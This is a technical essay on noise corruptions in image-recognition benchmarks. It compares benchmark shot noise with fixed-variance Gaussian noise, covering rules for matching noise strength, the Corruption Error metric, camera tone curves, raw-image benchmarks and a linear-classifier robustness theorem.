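Strength may also complicate comparisons between benchmarks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on corrupted 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones. The paper does not attribute this to noise power, and its statement also covers blur, weather and other corruptions. For the two noises, however, the constants alone could reverse the order of difficulty between CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

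### Ways to match two noises

An experimenter who wants a fair comparison has to choose what to make equal. Each rule leaves other properties free to differ.

| Rule | Held equal | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power over a dataset | Variance averaged over all test images | Power in any one image, placement within it, losses to clipping |
| Equal power per image | Variance averaged over each image | Placement within the image, losses to clipping |
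| Equal power after clipping | Mean squared difference between the clean and final noisy images | Placement, and how much of the difference is a brightness shift |
| Equal SNR | Signal strength relative to noise strength | Absolute power from image to image, placement |
| Equal difficulty for people | Human accuracy | Power, placement, difficulty for models |
| Equal difficulty for a reference model | That model's accuracy | Power, placement, difficulty for people and other models |

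Matching noise power over a whole dataset takes only one peak count per level, c = mean(x)/σ². To equal the power of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, the five peak counts would have to be about 70, 31, 14, 6.6 and 3.1 instead of 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3. For CIFAR-10-C, they would have to be about 296, 131, 74, 58 and 47. The first two are far below the current 500 and 250.

The relative strength of the two noises can still vary widely between individual pictures. With σ = 0.18 and the matched peak count of 14, a night scene with a mean of 0.15 receives a third as much shot-noise power as Gaussian power, while a snow scene with a mean of 0.8 receives 1.8 times as much. If some categories of object tend to appear in dark pictures, their scores will be higher under shot noise than under Gaussian noise, even though the dataset as a whole is balanced.

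**Power per image.** The experimenter can remove this imbalance by choosing the peak count c separately for every picture, about 4.6 for the night scene and 25 for the snow scene. Both noises then have the same total variance in each picture and differ mainly in how that variance is spread across it, so this rule suits a test of whether dependence on brightness matters in itself. Theoretical comparisons of noise placement also fix the total variance. The rule is less realistic, however, because it gives a dark scene a lower peak count than a bright one, while a camera with a fixed exposure and gain has the same peak count for both.

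Both rules above use the variance before clipping, but clipping removes a large part of the noise at full-size level 5. A uniform mid-grey picture and a picture that is half black and half white both have a mean of 0.5, and in both the noise power before clipping is 0.167 for shot noise and 0.144 for Gaussian noise. After clipping, the mean squared error in the grey picture is 0.120 for shot noise and 0.100 for Gaussian noise. In the black-and-white picture it is 0.071 for both, because shot noise does not change the black half and clipping removes more than half of its power in the white half.

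The experimenter can therefore no longer calculate a match from the mean brightness alone, and has to adjust the noise strength by trial on the actual pictures. Some of the remaining error is a steady shift in brightness rather than random scatter. At a white pixel, this shift accounts for about 36% of the squared error under shot noise and 32% under Gaussian noise.

One definition of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for a whole picture is the mean brightness divided by the square root of the noise power. This gives mean(x)/σ for Gaussian noise and √(c·mean(x)) for shot noise. When two noises act on the same clean picture, the signal is the same, so equal SNR by this definition means equal noise power per image.

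The rules give different results when one target applies to many pictures. An SNR of 5 requires a Gaussian σ of 0.03 for the night scene and 0.16 for the snow scene. The Gaussian noise is still uniform within each picture, but its strength depends on the picture's brightness. A study of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset measured SNRs for its noisy images, and such figures are easier to interpret alongside the definition of SNR used.

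Matching the average SNR of individual pixels gives a different peak count from matching noise power. For a picture with half its pixels at 0.1 and half at 0.9, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18, equal noise power requires a peak count of 15.4, while equal average pixel SNR requires 19.3. The shot-noise SNR is also undefined for pure black pixels, because the signal and the noise variance are both zero.

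**Difficulty for people.** The experimenter shows volunteers noisy pictures and adjusts each noise until they recognise the same share of objects under both. If a model still scores differently on the two noises, its relative sensitivity to them differs from that of human vision. The match holds only for the viewing conditions of the experiment, since people average out fine noise more easily from a distance and recognise less in a brief glimpse. *SwordBench* applied a rougher human standard when it excluded level 5 on the grounds that the damage often hides the object.

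**Difficulty for a reference model.** A model can replace the volunteers at far lower cost. *RDumb* (2023) does this in CCC, a benchmark for models that keep adapting during testing. Its creators measured a baseline model's accuracy under pairs of corruptions at many severities. They then built test sequences to keep that accuracy as close as possible to 34% in the easy version, 17% in the medium version and 2% in the hard version. As one corruption fades out and the next fades in, their severities change in steps of 0.25, so they can fall between the five standard levels.

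Calibrating the two noises against a baseline model's scores keeps a sequence from becoming much easier or harder when the type of damage changes. It is less useful for testing whether models in general are more fragile under one kind of noise. If the baseline is unusually sensitive to Gaussian noise, the calibration will weaken that noise until the sensitivity disappears from the scores. Other models with the same weakness will then also appear equally sensitive to both noises.

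### The Corruption Error

ImageNet-C's own score adjusts for difficulty after the test, leaving the images as they are. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. For corruption type k, the Corruption Error of a model f is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for model f) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for AlexNet),

where each E is the share of images that a network labels wrongly at one severity level of k. Published tables multiply the result by 100. A score of 80 means that the model made 80% as many errors as AlexNet over the five levels. The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, averages the scores for all 15 corruptions.

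Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the division because some corruptions are harder than others, and the harder ones would otherwise count for more in the average. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the same reason, but its formula uses a general baseline model instead of AlexNet.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate is useful for comparing models on one kind of noise, but it partly hides differences in how destructive the noises are. AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition, even if one is far more destructive than another. Suppose a model mislabels 40% of images under a weak noise and 45% under a strong one, while AlexNet mislabels 80% and 90%. The model's Corruption Error is 50 in both cases, although the strong noise causes more mistakes in both networks.

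*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's average error as 88.6428% for Gaussian noise and 89.4468% for shot noise. Multiplying these figures by the Corruption Errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published undoes the division by AlexNet's error and gives the approximate error rates below. Apart from AlexNet's, these rates are uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points because the published Corruption Errors are whole numbers.

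| Model | CE, Gaussian | CE, shot | Average error, Gaussian | Average error, shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 107 | 106 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| VGG-11 | 97 | 97 | 86.0% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 80 | 82 | 70.9% | 73.3% |

SqueezeNet scores slightly worse on Gaussian noise than on shot noise, but its error rates on the two are about equal. VGG-11 scores the same on both, though it probably makes slightly more errors under shot noise. ResNet-50, the most accurate of the four on clean images, has an error rate about 2.4 points higher under shot noise than under Gaussian noise. Shot noise has more power at every ImageNet-C level, so this gap is not evidence that shot noise is harder because it depends on brightness.

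AlexNet's error is a crude measure of the difference in difficulty, because it already averages near 89% and a stronger noise can raise it only a little. A better model's error has more room to rise, as ResNet-50's larger gap illustrates. Dividing by AlexNet's error therefore corrects only for the difference in difficulty as it affects AlexNet, and the scores of other models can still partly reflect the unequal strength of the noises.

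Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. Such a baseline would have an error of 100% for every noise, so the score would be the model's own average error. That would preserve the differences between noises that dividing by AlexNet's errors reduces. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) tabulates both Corruption Errors and unadjusted accuracies, and the unadjusted accuracies are the better starting point for comparing shot noise with Gaussian noise.

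A second score, the Relative Corruption Error, divides the increase in a network's error from clean to corrupted images by AlexNet's increase. ResNet-50 scores 104 for Gaussian noise and 107 for shot noise. It loses more accuracy than AlexNet under both but still makes fewer mistakes, because it mislabels only 23.9% of clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. This score has the same limitation for comparing noises, since AlexNet again receives 100 for each.

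*Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification* (2020) averages the Corruption Errors for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise into one score. Adding a wavelet filter, which separates coarse structure from fine detail, lowered this average error from 88.97 to 80.38 for the network ResNet-18. However, the average does not show whether the filter helped equally with fixed-variance and signal-dependent noise.

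## Sensor values and display values

Photon noise scales with the square root of the signal when values are linear. ImageNet-C and many other benchmarks add noise to display values, after a camera has applied its tone curve. The curve changes the relation between noise and brightness so much that, for mild noise, fixed-variance Gaussian noise is closer to photon noise than the benchmarks' own shot noise is.

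### From raw data to a picture file

A raw file holds the sensor's linear values before most of the processing. Each sensor site lies behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green sites. Cui, Yang and Harada (2025), in *RAW-Adapter*, review the steps that turn these measurements into a picture and note that their order varies between manufacturers. Five of them matter most for noise:

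- **White balance** multiplies each colour by a gain so that white objects look neutral. The gain multiplies the noise too. If red needs a gain of 2, white objects filled only half of the red scale, so red has half the peak count it would have without the gain.
- **Demosaicking** estimates the two missing colours at each site from neighbouring sites, so neighbouring pixels come to share some of their noise.
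- **Colour correction** replaces each colour with a weighted sum of all three. Suppose the new red is 1.7 × red − 0.5 × green − 0.2 × blue. If the three inputs have equal, independent noise, σ rises by a factor of √(1.7² + 0.5² + 0.2²), or about 1.8.
- **The tone curve** brightens dark values relative to bright ones.
- **Compression** discards faint, fine detail, including some of the noise.

Many cameras also smooth away noise and sharpen edges. On an evenly lit grey surface, the first three steps rescale and mix the noise, but its variance remains a linear function of brightness until the tone curve is applied.

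### What the tone curve does to photon noise

A common approximation to the tone curve is y = x^(1/2.2), where x is the linear value and y the display value, both from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It maps a linear value of 0.01 to a display value of 0.12, and a linear value of 0.22 to mid-grey, 0.5.

If the noise is small, the curve is almost straight over the range in which a pixel's value scatters, so it multiplies the noise by its slope at the clean value. *CFA Bayer image sequence denoising and demosaicking chain* (2018) gives this rule as f(v) = f(u) + f′(u)g(u)n, where u is the clean value, v the noisy value, g(u)n the noise and f′ the slope of the curve f.

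With c as the expected photon count at white, the derivation for photon noise takes three steps:

1. The standard deviation in linear values is √(x/c), or x^0.5/√c.
2. The slope of the curve is (1/2.2)·x^(1/2.2 − 1), or about 0.45·x^(−0.55).
3. Their product, the standard deviation in display values, is about **0.45·x^(−0.05)/√c**.

The slope falls with brightness almost exactly as fast as photon noise rises. From white down to 1% of white's light, σ drops to a tenth in linear values but increases by only 23% in display values. For the phone sensor that Azzari and colleagues measured, with a peak count of about 232, the formula gives a display σ of 0.030 at white and 0.032 at a quarter of white's light.

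### The Anscombe transform

Statisticians deliberately produce the same effect with a variance-stabilising transform, a curve that gives noise the same spread at every brightness. For photon noise, the curve's slope must be proportional to 1/√x, as the square root's is. With y = √x, the slope rule gives a σ of 1/(2√c) everywhere. The tone curve's exponent of 1/2.2, about 0.45, is close to the square root's 0.5, but this is a coincidence, since the tone curve exists to suit human perception of brightness.

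The plain square root works less well at small counts. For a count k with expected value λ, *Reconstruction Error Bounds for Compressed Sensing under Poisson or Poisson-Gaussian Noise* (2017) gives the variance of √(k + d) as approximately

1/4 + (3 − 8d)/(32λ).

Setting the constant d to 3/8 removes the second term and gives the Anscombe transform, 2√(k + 3/8), in which the factor of 2 raises the standard deviation from 1/2 to 1. *Optimal DN encoding for CCD detectors* (2009), on the compression of astronomical images, notes that real detectors also add read noise and therefore need a generalised version of the transform.

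Sources disagree about how many photons the transform needs. *Structure Detection in Low Intensity X-Ray Images* reports that σ varies strongly with the count below 30 photons per pixel, while *Reconstruction Error Bounds for Compressed Sensing under Poisson or Poisson-Gaussian Noise* describes the approximations as improving beyond about 4. Summing over the Poisson probabilities supports the lower figure, at least for σ, which after the transform is 1.00 at an expected count of 5, 0.85 at 1 and 0.34 at 0.1.

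The tone curve has no such correction for small counts. The true display σ is about 9% higher than the derived formula gives at an expected count of 5, and 35% higher at a count of 1. On the phone sensor, a count of 5 corresponds to a stored value of about 45 out of 255.

### Benchmark noise converted back to light

The derivation also works in reverse. The inverse curve, x = y^2.2, has a slope of 2.2·y^1.2, or about 2.2·x^0.55. Multiplying a benchmark's display noise by this slope gives the equivalent noise in linear values.

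| Noise | σ in display values | σ in linear values | Increase in linear σ from 1% light to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon noise in a camera | 0.45·x^(−0.05)/√c | x^0.5/√c | 10 times |
| Fixed-variance Gaussian | σ | 2.2·σ·x^0.55 | 12 times |
| Benchmark shot noise | √(y/c) | 2.2·x^0.77/√c | 35 times |
| Benchmark speckle | s·y | 2.2·s·x | 100 times |

When measured in linear light, the standard deviation of fixed Gaussian noise on display values grows as about the 0.55 power of light intensity, close to the 0.5 power of real photon noise. The benchmark's shot noise grows as about the 0.77 power because the benchmark draws Poisson counts from display values, which are not proportional to photon counts. By this measure, the fixed-variance test imitates photon noise more closely than the shot-noise test does. Albumentations' shot-noise function avoids this mismatch by applying the noise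 to linear values.

### Read noise and the darkest pixels

Real cameras differ from this calculation most in the shadows, because they add read noise and because ordinary picture files follow the sRGB standard, whose curve is not a pure power. Above x = 0.0031 the sRGB curve is y = 1.055·x^(1/2.4) − 0.055, and below that it is the line y = 12.92·x.

The next table gives the display σ in stored levels, on the 0-to-255 scale, calculated with the slope rule for a sensor that collects 10,000 electrons at white and has a read noise of 5 electrons. The last two rows show benchmark noise with the same strength at white as photon noise under the power curve.

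| Noise and curve | White | 10% light | 1% light | 0.1% light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon noise, power curve | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Photon and read noise, power curve | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Photon noise, sRGB curve | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Photon and read noise, sRGB curve | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Fixed-variance Gaussian | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Benchmark shot noise | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

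The straight segment covers stored values from 0 to about 10. Its slope is constant, so photon noise there again scales with the square root of the signal and decreases towards black. Read noise replaces most of the lost photon noise. The figure of 3.0 is somewhat too low because the noise at that point is more than half the signal, which is too large for the slope rule to be accurate.

In all four camera rows, noise is stronger in darker pixels, down to 1% of the light level of white. Kamann and Rother's noise model for testing image segmentation shows the same trend. Benchmark shot noise is instead weaker in darker pixels. Fixed-variance noise doesn't reproduce the increase in the shadows, but its error is much smaller than that of benchmark shot noise.

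### Other tone curves

For a power curve y = x^(1/g), the display σ of photon noise is proportional to x^(1/g − 1/2), which is constant at g = 2. A stronger curve, with g = 3, makes the noise at 1% light about 2.2 times as large as at white. With a weaker curve, where g is below 2, the noise grows with brightness. A comparison of the exponents shows that benchmark shot noise imitates photon noise more closely than fixed-variance noise does only if g is below 1.5. Its scaling is exactly right only at g = 1, where there is no tone curve.

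Cameras may also add an S-shaped contrast curve, steep in the mid-tones and flat near black and white. A simple example replaces the display value y with 3y² − 2y³. Photon noise is then about 2.4 times as strong at mid-grey as at an original display value of 0.1, and 2.9 times as strong as at 0.9. Neither constant variance nor square-root scaling describes this pattern.

A single power curve may therefore be too simple for real pictures. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) tested whether undoing such a curve makes noise in display values easier to model. It added an inverse curve with an adjustable g to two trainable noise models. During training, g moved from 2.2 to 1.2, where the curve barely changes the values, and the models' fit did not improve. The better model's error score (lower is better) was 3.072 without the curve and 3.092 with it. This suggests that other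 processing steps also shape the noise. However, the models may be flexible enough to learn how noise depends on brightness without the added curve, and the value of 1.2 does not measure any camera's tone curve.

### Strong noise and clipping

The slope rule assumes small noise, but many benchmark settings use noise too large for it. Setting 0.45/√c equal to a benchmark's Gaussian σ and solving for c gives the peak count at which photon noise would have that strength at white.

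| Setting | Gaussian σ | Equivalent photons at white | Equivalent photons at mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, level 1 | 0.04 | 129 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10-C, level 5 | 0.10 | 21 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet-C, level 1 | 0.08 | 32 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-C, level 3 | 0.18 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-C, level 5 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

At ImageNet-C's level 5, a sensor with the equivalent peak count would record no photons at a mid-grey pixel in about 73% of exposures, whereas Gaussian noise scatters the pixel's value around grey. If the expected count must be at least about 5, as it was for the Gaussian approximation to shot noise, the resemblance holds in the mid-tones and highlights of CIFAR-10-C and of ImageNet-C's first level, but fails at ImageNet-C's higher levels.

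Strong noise also shifts the average brightness, and the direction depends on whether the noise is added to sensor values or display values. Photon noise in the sensor values darkens the image on average. The tone curve flattens as light increases, so a photon count below the mean darkens a display value more than an equally large excess brightens it. The average display value is 3% below the clean one at an expected count of 5, and 24% below at an expected count of 1. Gaussian noise added to display values brightens the shadows, because clipping sets negative values to zero.

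### Noise shared between neighbouring pixels

Benchmarks draw independent noise for every pixel and colour, but demosaicking removes that independence. In *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulate demosaicking with bilinear interpolation, which fills in each missing colour value with an average of nearby measurements, and point out that this makes the noise spatially correlated.

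Interpolation fills in the missing green value at a red or blue site with the mean of four green neighbours. If those neighbours have independent noise with the same σ, the interpolated value has half that σ and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the four. Across the image, interpolation removes about 38% of the noise power in green and 44% in red and blue. The remaining noise is softer and blotchier than benchmark noise. Fixed-variance Gaussian noise and benchmark shot noise both lack this texture, so neither imitates a camera better in this respect.

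### When noise still depends on brightness after processing

Zhang and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the derivation. They plotted noise variance against brightness and found that Gaussian noise added directly to display values had nearly the same variance at every brightness, while the variance of noise added to simulated raw data still clearly depended on brightness after processing. They conclude that direct addition does not match real sensors. They do not state in the text whether dark or bright areas were noisier, or by how much.

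Zhang and colleagues take an ordinary clean picture, undo the tone curve with an exponent of 2.2, reverse the colour correction and white balance, and rearrange the values into a Bayer pattern. They then add Gaussian noise with variance k·x + σ², as in the Poisson-Gaussian model, and process the result back into a picture. The shot-noise coefficient k ranges from 0.001 to 0.01, equivalent to peak counts from 1,000 down to 100. The read-noise σ ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005.

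Their simulation uses the same tone curve as the derivation, so photon noise alone should again be nearly constant, except in the darkest areas. Read noise can explain a stronger dependence on the signal. For a grey pixel, ignoring demosaicking and colour correction, the slope rule and their settings give a display variance at 10% light about 1.2 to 1.5 times that at white. At 1% light, the variance is roughly 1.5 to 5 times that at white, and the ratio is highest where read noise is strongest relative to shot noise.

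The two claims therefore apply to different conditions. Display noise is nearly constant if the sensor collects plenty of light, read noise is small and the tone curve is close to a square root. It varies clearly with brightness if much of the picture lies in deep shadow or the camera brightens a dark exposure. With 10,000 electrons at white and a read noise of 5 electrons, read noise exceeds shot noise only below 0.25% of the light level at white, which is a stored value of about 17 under the power curve. With only 1,000 electrons at white, the threshold rises to 2.5%, a stored value of 48. This range matters much more in low-light studies than in tests on daylight photographs.

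Their realistic noise also helped with the task they studied, brightening dark photographs. They measured how close the results were to clean reference photographs using peak signal-to-noise ratio. A small enhancement network called FourLLIE reached 21.34 dB with the complete system and 20.31 dB without the raw-noise simulation. However, the test set had only 15 images, and they do not report a comparison with fixed-variance noise of the same strength. They also did not test image recognition.

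### RAW-Bench

RAW-Bench, a benchmark by Cui and colleagues, tests recognition on raw images with 17 corruptions, including noise. They argue that earlier robustness benchmarks mostly start from finished pictures and so miss damage that arises before processing. One part of the benchmark tests object detection on 4,259 photographs from a Nikon camera. The other tests segmentation, in which a model assigns a category to every pixel, on 1,153 photographs from an iPhone XS Max.

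The sensor-noise corruption combines shot noise and read noise, with a variance of δ_r² + δ_s·x, and adds a rounding error. Cui and colleagues do not state the values of δ_r and δ_s, so readers cannot match the noise to a peak count or an ImageNet-C level. The printed formula is also ambiguous. It adds the clean value twice, presumably through a slip in notation, and gives the rounding error a range of ±1/24 of full scale, although rounding to 12 bits should produce errors of only about ±1/8,192. If the code uses the printed range, the rounding term alone adds fixed-variance noise with a σ of 0.024.

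The table gives results for the smaller networks. The detection score is mean average precision, which reflects how well a network both finds and labels objects. The segmentation score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Both scores run from 0 to 100. RAW-Adapter is Cui and colleagues' own method, which learns its processing steps together with the recognition model. Augmentation here means random changes to the training images.

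| Training images | Method | Detection, clean | Detection, noisy | Segmentation, clean | Segmentation, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Raw input | 87.7 | 82.9 | 57.6 | 32.4 |
| Clean | RAW-Adapter | 88.7 | 82.9 | 57.6 | 30.7 |
| Clean, with augmentation | Raw input | 87.1 | 85.8 | 56.5 | 50.6 |
| Clean, with augmentation | RAW-Adapter | 88.9 | 87.8 | 58.6 | 52.2 |
| Same noise as in the test | Raw input | – | 86.2 | – | 50.5 |
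| Same noise as in the test | RAW-Adapter | – | 86.8 | – | 52.7 |

Noise lowered the score of the detector with raw input by 4.8 points, far less than out-of-focus blur, which reduced it to 38.0. Noise lowered the segmentation model's score by 25.1 points, or 44% of its clean score. Segmentation may be more sensitive to noise because it requires a decision at every pixel, but the cameras, models and possibly the noise strengths also differed.

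Training on images with the same noise recovered most of the loss in both tasks. In segmentation, a larger network with raw input then scored 58.9 on noisy images, 1.2 points below its clean score. In detection, the choice of curve made little difference after such training. Nine methods of preparing the raw data, including unprocessed raw values, logarithmic values and a conventional camera pipeline, scored between 85.5 and 86.8 with the smaller network. Adding RAW-Adapter's adjustable gain and smoothing filter to a larger detector did not help either, and its score on noisy images changed from 88.0 to 87.9. Cui and colleagues suggest that the filter may remove fine detail.

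The augmentation, which included fixed-variance Gaussian noise, greatly improved the results on signal-dependent noise. But it also varied brightness, colour and blur, and the published breakdown of its parts does not cover the sensor-noise test. RAW-Bench has no fixed-variance noise test, so it cannot show whether realistic noise would rank models differently from simple noise.

### SNIC

Simulated noise is realistic only if its strength matches that of real cameras, and manufacturers' figures can be wrong. Bhatt and Kaiser calibrated four cameras for SNIC (Synthesized Noisy Images using Calibration). They took pairs of pictures of their blank board and subtracted one picture in each pair from the other, which cancels fixed differences between pixels and leaves only random noise. They fitted a separate variance line for each colour channel at each ISO, the camera's sensitivity setting.

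The noise values that Apple stores in raw files from the iPhone 11 Pro cameras stopped rising at high ISO, although shot noise should keep growing as the camera amplifies a weaker signal. The calibrated lines had the same plateau. Bhatt and Kaiser attribute the plateau to the phone's smoothing of uniform areas, and they corrected the lines with photographs of textured scenes. For read noise on the iPhones, they used ten exposures in complete darkness at each ISO instead of a Gaussian distribution, which brought the simulated noise closer to real noise. The two Sony cameras did not need these dark exposures.

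The result was checked with NAFNet, a noise-removal network that had not been trained on any of the study's images. If simulated noise matches real noise, NAFNet should remove both equally well.

| Camera | Score on real noise | Excess with noise values from the raw file | Excess with SNIC calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 25.91 dB | 5.33 dB | 1.89 dB |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 27.48 dB | 3.73 dB | 1.73 dB |
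| Sony RX100 IV | 32.57 dB | 0.36 dB | 0.29 dB |
| Sony A7R III | 36.59 dB | 1.36 dB | 1.31 dB |

Simulated noise was easier to remove than real noise in every case. Calibration closed 54% to 64% of the gap for the iPhone cameras but made little difference for the Sony cameras, whose noise values come from Adobe and were already close. Even after calibration, the simulated iPhone noise was nearly 2 dB easier to remove than real noise. The finished dataset contains 6,602 images of 30 scenes, as both raw files and display pictures. It is meant for training noise-removal systems and has no recognition test.

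The iPhone smoothing could also bias other ways of measuring noise. Huang and colleagues, whose cameras include an iPhone 13 Pro Max, estimate each camera's variance function from flat patches in ordinary raw photographs, so they need no calibration board. But if a phone smooths flat areas most, those patches will understate the noise in the rest of the picture.

### The case for realistic noise and the case for simple noise

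Realistic noise is better for predicting how a model will perform with a particular camera, because performance may depend on noisy shadows, noise shared between neighbouring pixels and differences between colour channels, all of which simple benchmark noise lacks. Models for night driving or indoor surveillance will often be used in conditions where display noise is far from constant.

But realism requires an experimenter to choose a sensor, an ISO, a demosaicking method, a colour matrix and a tone curve, and any of these choices can change the score. Starting from ordinary picture files adds uncertainty because the original camera's processing is usually unknown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many raw images could have produced the same finished picture. Their fixed exponent of 2.2 makes the conversion repeatable but cannot recover the true sensor values.

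Faithful noise may also be too weak to test anything at the image sizes that recognition models use. Suppose a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide has the display σ of 0.030 calculated earlier, and software shrinks it to 224 pixels wide by averaging. Each new pixel combines a block about 18 pixels wide. Because only half of the sensor's sites measure green and a quarter measure red, σ falls by a factor of about 13 in green and 9 in red, to less than one stored level out of 255 in both colours. ImageNet-C's weakest Gaussian noise has a σ of about 20 levels.

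Fixed-variance Gaussian noise is therefore best understood as a controlled stress test. A single number sets its strength, anyone can reproduce it, and a change in a model's score does not depend on assumptions about a camera. At low strengths, it also scales with light almost correctly. Benchmark shot noise is just as easy to reproduce, but despite its name, it is not realistic when applied to display values. It is more useful as a second controlled pattern, with more of the noise in bright areas.

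## Why the placement of noise can matter to a classifier

When shot noise and fixed-variance Gaussian noise have equal power, they differ mainly in which pixels receive the most noise. Shot noise should harm a classifier's accuracy more than Gaussian noise does if the classifier relies on bright pixels, and less if it relies on dark ones. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a theorem that covers both cases and tests it on a deep network with brightness-dependent noise. The theorem compares the random noise that changes a classifier's label with the smallest deliberate alteration that would do so.

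### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

A linear classifier multiplies each colour value in an image by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. This gives the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and x is the image. The sign of the score determines which of two labels the image gets. An image with d colour values is a point in d-dimensional space. The points with a score of zero form a flat surface perpendicular to w, called the decision boundary.

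The worst-case perturbation follows the shortest path across the boundary, which runs along w and has length r = |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Random noise rarely points in that direction. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every value has a length of about σ√d, but only its component along w affects the score, and that component has a standard deviation of σ.

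*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a linear classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1. The clean image must then lie 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the decision boundary. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072 and the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. Random noise of this length causes an error in only 1% of draws, but a perturbation of length 0.23 along w is enough to reach the boundary.

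Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied cases between these extremes. They chose m random directions and searched for the smallest perturbation that combined only those directions. Its length is about √(d/m) times r. For a 224-pixel colour image, this is about 390 times r with one random direction and 10 times r when m is 1% of d. For VGG-19, a deep network trained on ImageNet, the average measured length was within 4% of the formula for every m they tested, the smallest being 1% of d.

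In one example, random noise caused a related network, VGG-F, to mislabel a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke. The noise was plainly visible, but a search over ten random directions found a much fainter perturbation that caused the same error.

### The theorem for a linear classifier

Franceschi and colleagues let the noise variance differ from pixel to pixel and describe the noise with a covariance matrix, Σ. If the noise is independent between pixels, Σ contains only the pixel variances, v₁, v₂ and so on. They fix the total variance at 1, so that only its placement can change. They then scale the noise up by a factor α until the label changes in a chosen share ε of random draws.

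For a linear classifier, the argument has three steps:

1. The noise changes the score by α times the sum of each pixel's weight multiplied by its noise.
2. The variances of independent terms add, so this change has a standard deviation of α·√(v₁w₁² + v₂w₂² + …), or α‖√Σ·w‖ in matrix notation.
3. The label changes when the score moves by more than r‖w‖ in the wrong direction. For a given ε, this fixes the ratio of α‖√Σ·w‖ to r‖w‖.

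The noise size divided by the distance to the boundary, α/r, is therefore of order

‖w‖/‖√Σ·w‖.

For ε below one-third, the theorem places α/r between √(1/(2 ln(1/ε))) and √(1/(1 − √(3ε))) times this expression. At ε = 0.15, these factors are 0.51 and 1.74. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, the exact factor can be calculated from the normal distribution and is 0.96. The wide range comes from general inequalities in the proof, not from where the noise falls.

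The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, but this matters little for the comparison with shot noise. The change in score is a sum of contributions from many pixels, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian even if the noise at each pixel is Poisson. This approximation fails if the classifier depends on only a few very dark pixels.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) derives the same dependence on covariance for a linear decision rule. The score variance is proportional to yᵀCy, where C is the noise covariance and the vector y takes the place of the weights.

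### A four-pixel example

In an image with four pixels of brightness 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, fixed-variance noise with a total variance of 1 gives each pixel a variance of 0.25. Shot noise with the same total variance divides it in proportion to brightness, giving the pixels variances of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05.

The table compares three classifiers. The error rates are calculated with the level 5 constants of CIFAR-10-C, σ = 0.1 and c = 50. With these constants, the two kinds of noise happen to have equal power in this image. The calculation assumes that the clean image lies 0.15 from each classifier's boundary and leaves out clipping.

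| Classifier | Weights | α/r, Gaussian | α/r, shot | Errors, Gaussian | Errors, shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasts the two bright pixels | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 13% |
| Contrasts the two dark pixels | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.7% | 0.04% |
| Weighs all four equally | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The α/r columns show ‖w‖/‖√Σ·w‖, omitting the factor that depends on ε. For the bright contrast, ‖w‖² is 2 and the score variance under shot noise is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, so the ratio is √(2/0.9), or about 1.5. For the dark contrast, the score variance is only 0.1, so the ratio is √(2/0.1), or about 4.5.

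Fixed-variance noise gives √4 = 2 for every classifier. Under shot noise, the classifier that contrasts the bright pixels makes about twice as many errors, and the one that contrasts the dark pixels makes almost none. For the third classifier, the increase in noise from the bright pixels equals the decrease from the dark ones, so its error rate does not change.

### Why placement can average out in a large image

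The effect of placement under shot noise depends on B, the average brightness of the image's colour values, with each value counted in proportion to its squared weight. At equal power, the score variance under shot noise is B/mean(x) times the variance under Gaussian noise. In the four-pixel example, this ratio is 1.8 for the bright contrast, 0.2 for the dark contrast and 1 for the classifier with equal weights.

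Franceschi and colleagues show that if w points in a random direction, α/r is usually close to √d wherever the noise falls. Each pixel then has an expected share of 1/d of the squared weight, so moving noise from one pixel to another makes no difference on average. For independent noise, it is enough for the squared weights to be uncorrelated with brightness, because B then equals the plain mean.

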